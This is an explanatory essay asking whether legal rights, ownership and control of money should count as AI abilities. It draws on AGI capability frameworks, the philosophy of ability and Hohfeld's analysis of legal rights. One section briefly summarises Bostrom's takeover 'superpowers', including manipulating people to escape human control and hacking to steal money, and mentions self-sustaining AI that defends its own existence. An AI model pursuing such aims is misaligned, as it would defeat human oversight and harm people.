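# Do legal rights and money count as AI abilities?

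## The question and the lists of AI abilities it concerns

Researchers, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies write lists of what AI systems can do. Most entries are skills, such as reasoning, remembering, using language and handling objects. Many of the lists are also attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people at most mental tasks.

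A proposed list of AI abilities might include five entries: can reason, can act in the world, has enforceable rights, can own property or intellectual property, and controls money. Most published lists have entries similar to the first two. None of the six schemes discussed below includes the other three, which concern how the law and other people treat a system. The question is whether those three belong beside the first two, in a separate record, or nowhere. This is separate from whether AI systems *should* have rights or property, because somebody could favour AI property rights and still keep them off a list of abilities, or oppose them and still want the list to show which systems had them.

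In ordinary English, "can" covers skill, opportunity, permission and legal standing, which hides the difficulty of deciding what counts as an ability. *Should AIs be people too*, an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes legal personhood (the status of an entity that can hold legal rights or duties in its own name) as a "recognised ability". Its examples of rights include the ability to own property, to sue and to open a bank account. This usage is fine in itself, but a list of everything that can follow the word "can" would put reasoning and bank accounts in the same category.

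The three contested entries also differ from one another. A legal right is a protection, permission or power that the law gives someone and public authorities will enforce, so no AI system has one until the law somewhere grants it. Owning something means having title to it, which is legally recognised ownership rather than physical possession. Controlling money means being able in practice to decide where it goes, with or without title to it. A program that holds the only password to an account controls the money in it, even if a company owns all of it. A child may own a trust fund without having any control over it. A system could therefore control money in a country where it can own nothing, and an argument that settles one entry may not settle the others.

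Much of the dispute depends on which of two senses of ability is meant. Narrow ability is what a system could do if somebody gave it suitable means and permission, so it depends on the system itself. Wide ability is what a system can do in its actual situation, which requires narrow ability plus the means and opportunity to use it. For example, a model that picks profitable trades has only the narrow ability to trade when it runs on a laptop with no connection to a market. Connecting it to a funded brokerage account gives it the wide ability too, without changing the model's parameters. The model keeps both abilities if its operator then forbids it to trade but leaves the connection in place.

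### What the lists are for

There may be no single right rule for what goes on a list of AI abilities, because people keep such lists for different reasons. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which surveys 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, deliberately does not look for a universally best definition. It argues that people define AI in order to build it, study its effects or regulate it, and that a definition suited to one purpose may work badly for another. The same is true of a rule for what goes on a list, as the trading model shows.

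A developer who wants to know whether this year's model trades better than last year's has to test both with equal accounts, so account size can't count toward the score. Counting legal rights would distort the measurement even more, because a parliament could raise every model's score overnight, without any new research. A country could also move ahead of others by passing a law. Definitions already affect such comparisons. LawAI cites work by Murdick and others in which the choice of what counts as AI research changed the measures used to compare countries and laboratories.

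An economist who wants to predict AI's effects, by contrast, needs to know what systems have and what the law lets them do with it. She learns little about next year's markets from what a model could do with an account it will never receive. The contested entries are therefore relevant to her, but they need not be on the same list as the skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes a set of AI ability ratings for this kind of forecasting. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* restricts the ratings to what AI could technically do and leaves economic, regulatory and ethical barriers to further analysis.

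Risk assessors need to know how much money the trading model has now and what damage it could do if it obtained money, since somebody might give it some or it might steal some. AI evaluators use the word "affordance" for a resource or opportunity for influencing the world that is available to a system, such as internet access, and a funded account fits that description.

A legislature deciding whether AI systems may own property learns nothing from an entry saying they cannot, because the entry only repeats the legislature's own earlier decision. It needs evidence about how systems would manage property if they had it, which is evidence of narrow ability. Once a legal category exists, however, regulators do need to know which systems fall under it, so its wording matters. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria LawAI reports, says a legal definition should be neither too broad nor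 too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could put nuclear weapons into space without technically putting them in orbit. A safety rule that applied only to AI systems that *own* assets would similarly miss every system that controls money held in a company's name.

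Schuett's examples of capabilities that a legal definition might target include the ability to make legally significant decisions, which comes close to a legal entry on a list of abilities. The phrase most naturally describes a system whose output changes somebody's legal position, for example by refusing them a benefit. In that case the system makes the decision, but the authority behind it belongs to the agency that runs the system, and the system has no legal standing of its own.

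### Potential and deployment

The most explicit rule of inclusion comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas and drew from them six principles that any definition should meet:

1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. What a system accomplishes matters; whether it thinks like a human or is conscious does not.
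2. Focus on generality and performance. A system has to do many kinds of task, and do them well.
3. Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are essential, while physical tasks add generality but are not a requirement.
4. Focus on potential, not deployment. A demonstration that a system can do the tasks is enough, whether or not anybody puts it to work.
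5. Focus on ecological validity. Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life.
6. Focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The sixth principle leads to a table of levels, which starts from a baseline of no AI and rises through Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional (originally called "Virtuoso") and Superhuman. Competent, Expert and Exceptional are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman means better than everyone. A second dimension separates narrow systems from general ones. "Narrow" here means limited to a few tasks, which is a different sense from the one in "narrow ability".

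The fourth principle decides whether rights and money count as abilities. Morris and colleagues argue that requiring deployment would bring in "non-technical hurdles such as legal and social considerations", along with ethical and safety concerns. They make the same point against OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, and legal or other obstacles might keep a technically capable system from being used. If a legal obstacle to using an ability does not count against the ability, then being granted a legal right can hardly count as an ability. The principle does admit a hypothetical version of each contested entry, such as managing a portfolio well in a test, or drafting a contract that would bind the parties if someone with the standing to do so signed it.

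Principles four and five conflict slightly. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users struggle to write prompts that produce its best work. They conclude that good benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. If a clumsy interface can lower a rating, someone could ask why a missing bank account can't. The best reply is probably that the fifth principle governs the choice of test tasks. A realistic test of a trading agent would include an account with realistic fees and delays, which the testers would supply.

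The same paper has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from a human doing everything to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels of this scale, but designers and users choose the level and may reasonably choose a lower one than the technology allows. Spending money without a human's approval looks much more like a level of autonomy than a level of ability. Even *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article about legal rights for AI systems, makes a similar separation. It borrows OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and stresses that AGI is "about what the system can do", not about whether the system is conscious or a person in the metaphysical sense.

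### Lists modelled on human abilities

Later lists are modeled on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and skill of its thinking. Its categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test data. The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 after five years of work with more than 50 experts. In March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed ten "cognitive faculties" drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Each column below gives the entries of one list, and entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

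| Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Language | Perception |
| Reading and writing | Social interaction | Generation of text, speech and actions |
| Mathematics | Problem solving | Attention |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Creativity | Learning |
| Working memory | Metacognition and critical thinking | Memory |
| Long-term memory storage | Knowledge, learning and memory | Reasoning |
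| Long-term memory retrieval | Vision | Metacognition |
| Visual processing | Manipulation | Executive functions |
| Auditory processing | Robotic intelligence | Problem solving |
| Speed | | Social cognition |

Law and finance appear in the details of these lists as subjects to know about. A system could answer every question on them without having the legal standing to sign a lease. Burnell and colleagues place legal and financial knowledge under memory, next to medicine and history. Hendrycks and colleagues include a sample question on the difference between nominal and real interest rates.

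Hendrycks and colleagues take the narrowest view of what counts as an ability. They want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors", so they exclude motor skills and touch. This suggests they would exclude a bank account too, since it is further from the mind than a robot arm is. They also reject a definition reportedly used by OpenAI and Microsoft, that AGI is an AI able to generate 100 billion dollars in profit, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for systems that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend their own existence, and they note that strategically important types of AI may arrive before or after AGI. AI systems with money belong under that discussion, outside the ten components.

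Counting rights and money as abilities would change how AI systems score. Each of the ten components carries 10% of the total, and GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 57%. Adding rights, ownership and control of money as three further components of equal weight would limit a system that matched an educated adult in every cognitive respect to ten thirteenths, or 77%. Its developers could not recover the missing 23 points by improving its cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, but their complaint about "capability contortions" suggests they would object to this one. These are workarounds that make a system look more generally able than it is, such as an internet search that covers for an unreliable memory. Money can have the same effect, because a system that hires a competent human translator gets a translation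 without being able to translate.

The OECD's boundary is wider. Two of its nine indicators, Manipulation and Robotic intelligence, are physical, and the reference point is the range of human abilities that people use in jobs. Each indicator has five levels, with the top one standing for full human equivalence, and the ratings from November 2024 put AI between levels 2 and 3. Those ratings are now old, and in the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the project team lists updating the indicators as a priority for 2026. The indicators leave out licences, contracts and budgets, even though people use these at work, because the OECD grounds the indicators in human psychology and holding a licence is not a psychological trait. A later OECD paper compares the nine indicators with the requirements of occupations and treats a small gap as a sign of high potential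 exposure to AI. An occupation could therefore show a small gap even where the law requires a human to give the final signature. That is a fair result for a measure of potential exposure, as long as nobody reads it as a forecast of who will lose work.

The experts were willing to look beyond performance at least once. The OECD technical report contains a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, which the team left out of the beta release. If consciousness is anything at all, it is a property of the system, so there is a stronger case for including it than for including legal ownership of a house.

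Burnell and colleagues come closest to counting an AI's resources toward its score. Modern AI systems consist of a model together with instructions, tools and sometimes other models, and these parts are hard to separate, so they recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under this rule, testers would evaluate an agent together with any payment tool its developer had built in. But the people in the comparison group must have the same tools. If the same requirement applied to money, the humans and the agent would have equal funds, and any remaining difference in their results would be a difference in skill. Their entry for tool use likewise covers the ability to *use* external objects, systems or resources and does not mention having them.

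Their scoring method raises a further obstacle. Testers give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms. Almost every adult in such a sample has some enforceable rights, so an entry for rights would place a system either below everyone or level with everyone, without measuring degrees. Control of money does come in degrees, but a system would outrank most of the sample as soon as somebody put a million dollars in its account, and fall to the bottom when they withdrew it. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the framework, invited outsiders to build the missing tests in a hackathon, but it is hard to see what task could test whether a system holds a patent.

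### Lists built around power and results

A different tradition starts from what an AI system could bring about. In his book *Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives six:

- intelligence amplification, for improving the AI's own intelligence
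- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for building weapons or surveillance
- economic productivity, for making money to spend on the takeover

Money comes up twice in Bostrom's list of six superpowers, both times as something a skill brings in. Neither wealth nor any legal right is itself a superpower. The absence of legal rights is unsurprising, since one of the six consists largely of breaking the law. Under Bostrom's rule, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so whether an AI has one depends on the world around it as well as on the AI. This weakens the case for excluding wealth, which also depends on what everybody else has. The computer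 scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If Davis is right, a list of sources of power should record assets separately from intelligence, since neither can be inferred from the other.

One reader of the summary feared a trading AI that came to hold trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets and make buyers sign on paper in person before it tolerated such dominance. They disagreed about whether other people would keep honouring the AI's gains, not about its skill at trading.

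Only one of the six schemes has an economic entry with a formula. Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) rates AI agents on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool economy, self-revision, coordination, embodiment, world-model fidelity and economic throughput. It borrows the idea from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki presents the scale as a complement to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. He writes that their definition describes a system's cognitive endowment, while his scale describes what the system can reliably do in open-ended settings. What his scale describes sounds like wide ability.

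The raw score for economic throughput is the number of tasks an agent completes per hour at a target quality, divided by its hourly cost in US dollars. An agent that finishes twelve acceptable tasks an hour and costs three dollars an hour to run scores four tasks per dollar, however much money it has. "Tool economy" measures how many of the required kinds of tool an agent can use and how well it copes when their interfaces change, so it doesn't depend on wealth either. Chojecki also keeps the accounting of resources fixed for as long as a leaderboard runs, expressly so that a bigger budget cannot be mistaken for greater capability. His rule on money therefore agrees with that of Morris and colleagues, even though he wants to measure agents in something like working conditions.

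Adding an axis for legal rights would damage Chojecki's overall index because of how he combines the axes. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which he chose to penalise systems with uneven scores. With equal weights, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, each between 0 and 1. Nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72, and a single score of zero brings the whole index to zero. With a legal rights axis, every system without rights would therefore score zero overall, so the index could not distinguish a chess program from an automated scientist. Chojecki could make the axis optional, as he does for embodiment, but if no system could score on it, it would never contribute to the index.

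Permission still affects scores on the autonomy axis, which counts how many actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap is 50, an agent that works through 50 steps alone gets full marks. Now suppose its operator insists on approving every payment, and a payment falls due at every tenth step. If approvals count as interruptions, the raw score falls to 10 out of 50, though the agent is just as skilled. Testers can prevent this by setting the same approval rules for every agent they compare. Outside the test, each operator sets its own rules, so a high autonomy score in the laboratory doesn't mean the agent may spend money without asking.

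## Ability, means and permission

A concert pianist on a train with no piano cannot play the piano there, but she can play it in the sense that she still has the skill. Philosophers have several pairs of terms for these two senses of "can". The pairs do not quite match, and which sense money belongs under depends on the pair used.

### Narrow and wide ability

The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Sugar's power to dissolve in water is a disposition and not an ability, because sugar is not an agent. The entry counts the power to speak French as an ability but not the power to understand it, because understanding a sentence is not usually an action.

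By that standard, several entries on the published AI lists, such as perception and general knowledge, are not abilities. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for almost any power of a system, and there is no need to correct them. Requiring an action still helps with the contested entries. "Has $1,000" and "owns a patent" describe a system's relation to a thing, and a right against deletion concerns what other people may not do to the system, so none of these has even the form of an ability. "Can pay a supplier" and "can sign a binding contract" do name actions, although signing a binding contract also requires a legal power, which is the standing to change legal relations by one's own act.

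Even fairly simple systems can meet the requirement of an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile across seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each comes in degrees, and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room already has some agency, though its profile is low. Chai and Railton locate the capacities in a system's architecture, so acting belongs to the system in much the same way as reasoning does. Their list doesn't include resources or legal status. Its last item, autonomy, is easily confused with permission, as is the autonomy axis on Chojecki's scale.

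The encyclopedia distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball, has the specific ability to serve, because nothing is missing. The same player miles from any court and without a racquet has only the general ability. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a different distinction, between narrow and wide ability. Clarke examines her account in detail in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*. Vihvelin describes a narrow ability as "what it takes" to do something, which includes the physical and psychological capacity to use one's skill. Missing means or external obstacles can remove a wide ability. A guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if there is no guitar nearby, if the only guitar is in a closet that will not open, or if a bully will tackle her when she reaches for it.

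A pianist with broken fingers shows that the two distinctions differ. She keeps her general ability, since she has forgotten nothing, but she loses the narrow ability until the bones heal, because her fingers are part of her. The pianist on the train has both abilities. Vihvelin adds that two people who are exact internal duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same narrow abilities, whatever their surroundings. For people this is a thought experiment, but a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model with identical parameters. If it gives only one copy a bank account, all the copies still have the same narrow abilities.

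It is also unclear where an AI system ends. Vihvelin holds that a guitarist who is sound asleep lacks the narrow ability to play. A model file on a disk, with no processor running it, resembles a sleeping guitarist, but it also resembles a guitarist without a guitar. The second comparison, which treats the processor as means, is more useful, because otherwise a model would lose all its narrow abilities whenever a data centre restarted its machines. This is a convention, though, and it causes problems when testers measure reasoning.

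The best-known attempt to define ability is the conditional analysis. As the encyclopedia states it, S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. By this test, an agent has the ability to pay a bill when its account is funded but not when the account is empty, so the analysis fits wide ability. To fit narrow ability, the condition must be that S would do A if S had suitable means and permission and tried.

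Both versions face difficult cases. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders might pick one up if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try, and Vihvelin accepts that a pathological fear can remove a narrow ability. Similarly, if developers train a model to refuse all payments, its refusal comes from its parameters, whereas an operator's ban leaves the model unchanged. Whether the training removed the ability or only the inclination to use it probably depends on how easily a user could get around the training.

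### Having money and being able to pay

Political theorists have needed similar distinctions to decide who has power. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, separates ability from "ableness", his word for what people can do in their actual circumstances. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since they can chew and digest it, but not the ableness, because they cannot afford it. Ableness is therefore close to wide ability.

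Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, finds Morriss's vocabulary artificial but keeps the distinction. He calls ableness "context-bound" ability and contrasts it with "context-transcending" ability, which holds across a range of standard situations. He writes that somebody's context-transcending ability is greater the more obstacles they can overcome with their existing capacities and resources. A billionaire who can pay to get past most obstacles would therefore have a great deal of it. It is also natural to say that she has the general ability to pay for dinner, because she stays rich in most of the situations she is likely to meet. But paying is not a narrow ability of hers, since an exact duplicate of her without the money could not pay. Anybody who wants to keep money off a list of abilities therefore needs Vihvelin's distinction rather than the contrast between general and specific ability.

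The cause of an obstacle makes no difference to ableness. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023) quotes a passage from Morriss's book in which a man called Abel cannot get out of a locked room, and it does not matter to him whether somebody locked him in or the wind blew the door shut. Similarly, an agent that cannot pay a bill is in the same position whether its account is empty, a statute forbids the bank to serve it or a cable has failed. The cause does matter to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because changing a law takes longer than replacing a cable.

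Morriss also describes a machine that makes rain at the press of a button, and asks whether its owner has the power to make rain on a day when it would have rained anyway. A gardener would say yes, because the gardener cares about being sure of rain, not about who causes it. By the same reasoning, an agent with access to its owner's account has the power to get the rent paid even in months when the owner would have remembered to pay it.

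Money is not an ability on any of these views. The philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished a power from its exercise and from its vehicle, which is whatever gives a thing the power. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle, a particular drinker's intoxication is the exercise, and the power to intoxicate is distinct from both. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Kenny says that Hume tried to reduce powers to their exercises and Descartes tried to reduce them to their vehicles. Morriss applied the point to politics and called equating power with resources the vehicle fallacy. Lukes says that social scientists and military analysts have confused power with resources such as wealth, status and weapons. His examples include Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where American military superiority did not amount to power.

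Concluding that an agent cannot pay because it has never paid would confuse an ability with its exercise. Google DeepMind's rule of rating AI systems by their potential, not their deployment, avoids this mistake. Listing "has money" as an ability would commit the vehicle fallacy, which confuses an ability with something that helps make it possible. A program may have funds in an account but be unable to pay because a court has frozen them. A shopping agent with its user's card can pay although it has no money of its own. Similarly, a model's parameters make its reasoning possible, but a list of abilities would not normally include "has a trillion parameters".

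Rewording the entry as "can pay" avoids the fallacy, so the fallacy alone is not a reason to leave money off the list. The new wording should refer to the intentional ability to pay, which requires control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in what philosophers call the simple sense, but she had no control over the result. A program that sends money because of a bug is able to pay only in that sense. Abilities can also be more or less local, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for those that work only in a narrow range of conditions. An agent that can pay only through one shop's checkout page has a very local ability.

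Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that measuring power by resources is not always a fallacy. He says the power of money is relative to its distribution, so a measure that takes the distribution into account can measure power. Suppose an agent with $1,000 bids for a web address at an auction. If no rival has more than $500, the agent can be certain of winning. If a rival then receives $2,000, the agent can no longer be certain, even though its own balance hasn't changed. On Dowding's view, a list should record how much an agent has compared with the other bidders. This measures power better than the balance alone, but it also makes the entry depend on other bidders' money, so the entry is less a description of the system itself.

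The same amount of money can also be more useful to one holder than to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* makes this point about people, who vary in their ability to turn resources into real opportunities. Supporters of the approach, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, therefore ask what people are able to do and be, not only how much they have.

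### Three tests

Three tests help distinguish narrow abilities from means and permissions. Each keeps the system's internal workings the same and changes something else, such as the number of copies, the law or the location.

**Copying.** Suppose an agent that negotiates purchases holds $1,000, and its operator makes nine copies of it. The ten agents can negotiate ten deals at once, but they still have only $1,000 between them. If every copy has the password, each can spend the money until another has spent it. Reasoning passes the copying test easily. The skill involved in acting also passes, since ten copies of a program that controls a robot arm all have the skill to pick up a cup, though they may have to take turns with the arm. Whether a right passes depends on the wording of the law. A right that belongs to one registered system need not extend to its copies, but a statute protecting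 "every system of this type" would protect all ten.

Suppose a parliament passes an act at midnight that lets AI systems hold bank accounts and sign contracts. By morning the systems may have new wide abilities, even though nobody has changed the systems themselves and they would get the same results on a reasoning benchmark as the day before. Human offices work the same way. According to Fair Start Movement, Morriss used the British prime minister's power to dissolve Parliament as an example of how people ordinarily talk about power. A 2011 statute in effect took that power away, and a 2022 statute restored it. Prime ministers became less powerful in 2011 without becoming less skilled at politics. An agent's control of money can also change overnight, if a court freezes its account or somebody pays into it while the agent is idle.

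Suppose the operator moves the agent to an equally good server in another country. The agent keeps its reasoning and its skill at acting, even if it loses its connections to local machines. A London taxi driver on holiday in Tokyo still knows the streets of London. The agent keeps its legal rights only if the new country recognises them. It may lose access to an ordinary bank account, but if it controls cryptocurrency through a secret key in its memory, it can spend that money as easily as before.

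| | Copying | Overnight change in the law | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Every copy has it | No change | Survives on equal hardware |
| Acting | Every copy has the skill, but copies may share equipment | Skill stays the same, permission may change | Skill survives, connections may not |
| Rights | Depends on the wording of the law | Can appear or disappear | Survive only where the new country recognises them |
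| Money | The total does not grow | A law can freeze or release it | Depends on the kind of account |

No single test is enough to distinguish abilities from legal rights and money. A right that belongs to a whole type of system passes the copying test, and cryptocurrency passes the relocation test. Each fails another test, because a parliament can repeal the right and copying a secret key does not copy the coins. An agent can lose control of its cryptocurrency without changing internally, even though the key is stored in its memory and looks like part of it. This happens if a human with another copy of the key empties the account.

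### Abilities that depend on surroundings

The tests show whether something depends on the system alone, so they would settle what counts as an ability only if every real ability depended on the system alone. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. A key has the power to open a particular door, and it loses that power if somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself is unaltered. A defender of the tests might answer that the key has only the power to open locks of a certain shape. The key does have that power, but it is different from the power to open this door. If the lock on her house has been changed, a woman who is locked out can't get in with the old key, even though it would still open a lock of the old shape in another town.

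A password is a key in this sense. An agent loses the power to spend from an account when the bank resets its password, but by McKitrick's standard the power was real while it lasted. If she is right, an item that fails all three tests may still be an ability, just not a narrow one. The tests then show which kind of ability a contested entry describes, but whether that kind belongs on a list needs a separate argument.

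Even the ability to reason may not depend entirely on the reasoner. Clarke mentions the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's history and surroundings. On that view, if a chemist had an exact duplicate who had always lived on a planet without water, the duplicate could not think about water, so the ability to have certain thoughts would not be narrow. The same might apply to intentional actions, since acting intentionally seems to require a thought about what one is doing. This is more of a problem for Vihvelin's definition than for people who list abilities, because the two chemists would give the same answers in an exam.

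Computing power and tools cause more trouble in practice. *Abilities to do otherwise*, a paper on free will, argues that the definition of an ability must include circumstances in which one would expect to see it exercised. For human examinees, these circumstances, such as being awake and having enough time, are often too obvious to mention. For AI systems, they are settings that testers choose, and the choice changes the score. In November 2025, Google reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code. Google also reported a score of 41.0% without tools for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each question.

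A bigger computing budget can have a larger effect. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs visual puzzle tests, tried a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with two computing budgets. The model scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Most of the extra computing went into sampling 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of 6. Neither o3 nor Gemini 3 Pro is its developer's latest model, but the comparisons show that a score can change by 8 or 12 points without retraining.

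Measured reasoning can therefore fail the same tests as money. An agent's score falls if it moves to a server that is too small, or if ten copies have to share one computing budget. Computing also costs money, so an agent with a larger account can buy itself a better score. Somebody could reasonably ask why a list of abilities should include the score but not the account.

The best way to separate abilities from resources is to give systems the same resources and see what differences remain, as a fair test of trading models does with account size. Two models with the same computing budget and tools can still get different scores. But if testers give two systems $1,000 each, the entry "has $1,000" no longer distinguishes them, and neither does an entry for legal rights if their rights are equal. "Can pay" is a slightly better candidate for an ability, because a chess program could not pay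 anybody even with a full account. However, an agent that can already operate a web browser should be able to pay easily.

Even when resources are held fixed, the tester must decide which tools are part of the ability and which only make it seem present. Clarke describes a similar difficulty in Vihvelin's theory. A fragile vase may survive a blow because it is wrapped in packing, which "masks" its fragility. If a sturdy brick breaks when struck because an explosive is attached to it, the explosive "mimics" fragility. Vihvelin wants to judge dispositions only in test cases without masks or mimics. Clarke objects that the possible masks and mimics are endless and need have nothing in common, so it is hard to identify them without already using the idea of the disposition in question.

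A blocked payment system can mask an AI agent's ability to pay. The "capability contortions" that Hendrycks and colleagues criticize are mimics, but the same resource can be a mimic in one test and not in another. Web search mimics a good memory in a memory test but is an ordinary working tool in a test of research skill. A funded account could be a mimic in a test of translation and standard equipment in a test of running a small business. Whoever writes the list has to say exactly what each entry means, including which resources they are assuming, before any of the tests can give a clear result.

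## Legal rights, legal powers and legal personhood

Lawyers use "right" for several relations, so the entry "has enforceable rights" could mean several things. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld separated four of them: claims, liberties, powers and immunities. One party holds each of these in relation to another party, whose position Hohfeld called the "correlative".

Suppose a café owner has an AI agent that orders her coffee beans. The agent compares prices and accepts a supplier's offer of 20 kilos at a fixed price. Under current law, all the resulting rights belong to the café owner, not the agent.

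| Relation | The café owner's side | The supplier's side (the correlative) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier owes her 20 kilos of beans | Duty: it must deliver them |
| Liberty | She may compare other suppliers' prices before ordering | No claim: it cannot demand that she refrain |
| Power | She can turn the offer into a contract by accepting it | Liability: her acceptance changes its legal position |
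| Immunity | The agreed price stands unless she consents to a change | Disability: it has no power to raise the price alone |

Claims and liberties are easy to confuse. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, gives the example of Jane, who has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house. This right is only a liberty, because the neighbour may put up a tall fence. Similarly, the café owner is free to read a supplier's price list, but the supplier may put it behind a password. If she had a claim to see the prices, the supplier would have to show them to her.

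Suppose a new statute gave the agent itself a claim to the beans. That claim would be the supplier's duty to deliver them, and the agent would have it even when it wasn't running. An immunity against price rises would be the supplier's lack of a power to raise the price, and a liberty to compare prices would be the absence of a duty not to compare them. None of these rights consists in anything the agent does. A legal power looks more like an ability, because it concerns what its holder can bring about.

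Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave an older and simpler account in *The Common Law* (1881). He defined a legal right as permission to exercise certain natural powers and, on certain conditions, to obtain protection, restitution or compensation with the aid of the public force. This definition separates a right from the ability it protects. The café owner could carry a sack of beans home before she had any right to it. Buying the sack gives her permission to take it, and a court will act against the supplier if he keeps both the beans and the money.

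The definition also suggests that we can check whether a right exists by asking what officials would do about a violation. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, calls this a gimmick and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a face. On Holmes's account, the announcement gave Sophia rights only as far as some public authority would act on it, so a list that counted such announcements as rights would overstate the rights AI systems have.

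Holmes's account works less well for legal powers. If the café owner writes a will without the required witnesses, the will has no effect, but nobody uses force against her. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used such cases to argue that rules for making wills and contracts serve a different purpose from rules that impose duties, because they give people a way to carry out their wishes.

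### Legal power as an ability

Hohfeld suggested "(legal) ability" as the nearest synonym for "legal power". On the conditional analysis of ability, the café owner's legal power is also an ability, since she would become a party to a contract if she tried to accept the offer. People also use "can" for other legal powers, as when they say that a registrar can marry a couple or that a president can pardon a prisoner.

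But the result comes from the law, not from the person acting. Hart compared this to the scoring rules of a game. A girl who kicks a ball between two posts in an empty park may move exactly as a player does in a match, but she does not score a goal. Now suppose that only one of two copies of the ordering agent runs in a country where AI systems may contract in their own names. Both send the same message accepting the same offer, but only the copy in that country becomes a debtor, although the two are internally identical. A legal power is therefore not a narrow ability, and it fails the test of an overnight change in the law for the same reason.

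Many real skills depend on other people, as legal powers do, but they also have to be learned. Nobody could speak French if French speakers had not settled what the words mean. Still, a person who speaks French has learned something, and she would have to learn more if the vocabulary changed. If a parliament withdrew an agent's power to contract and restored it a year later, the agent would have nothing to relearn.

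An act can also change legal relations without exercising a legal power. A driver who dents a parked car acquires a duty to pay for the damage, but it would be odd to say that she exercised a legal power. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an act exercises a power if the law gives it its effect partly because it is desirable for people to be able to make that change when they want to. The law makes contracts binding partly for this reason, but that is not why it requires the driver to pay. If Raz is right, whether an agent has a legal power depends partly on lawmakers' reasons, which nobody could discover by examining the agent.

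A legal power can be part of a wide ability, but it is not one by itself. A woman who doesn't know how to write a will and has no paper still has the legal power to make one. To have the wide ability to make a valid will, she needs that power, enough understanding, something to write on and the required witnesses. Similarly, whether an AI system "can sign a binding contract" depends on at least two things, its skill and its legal standing, and a single yes or no wouldn't show which was missing.

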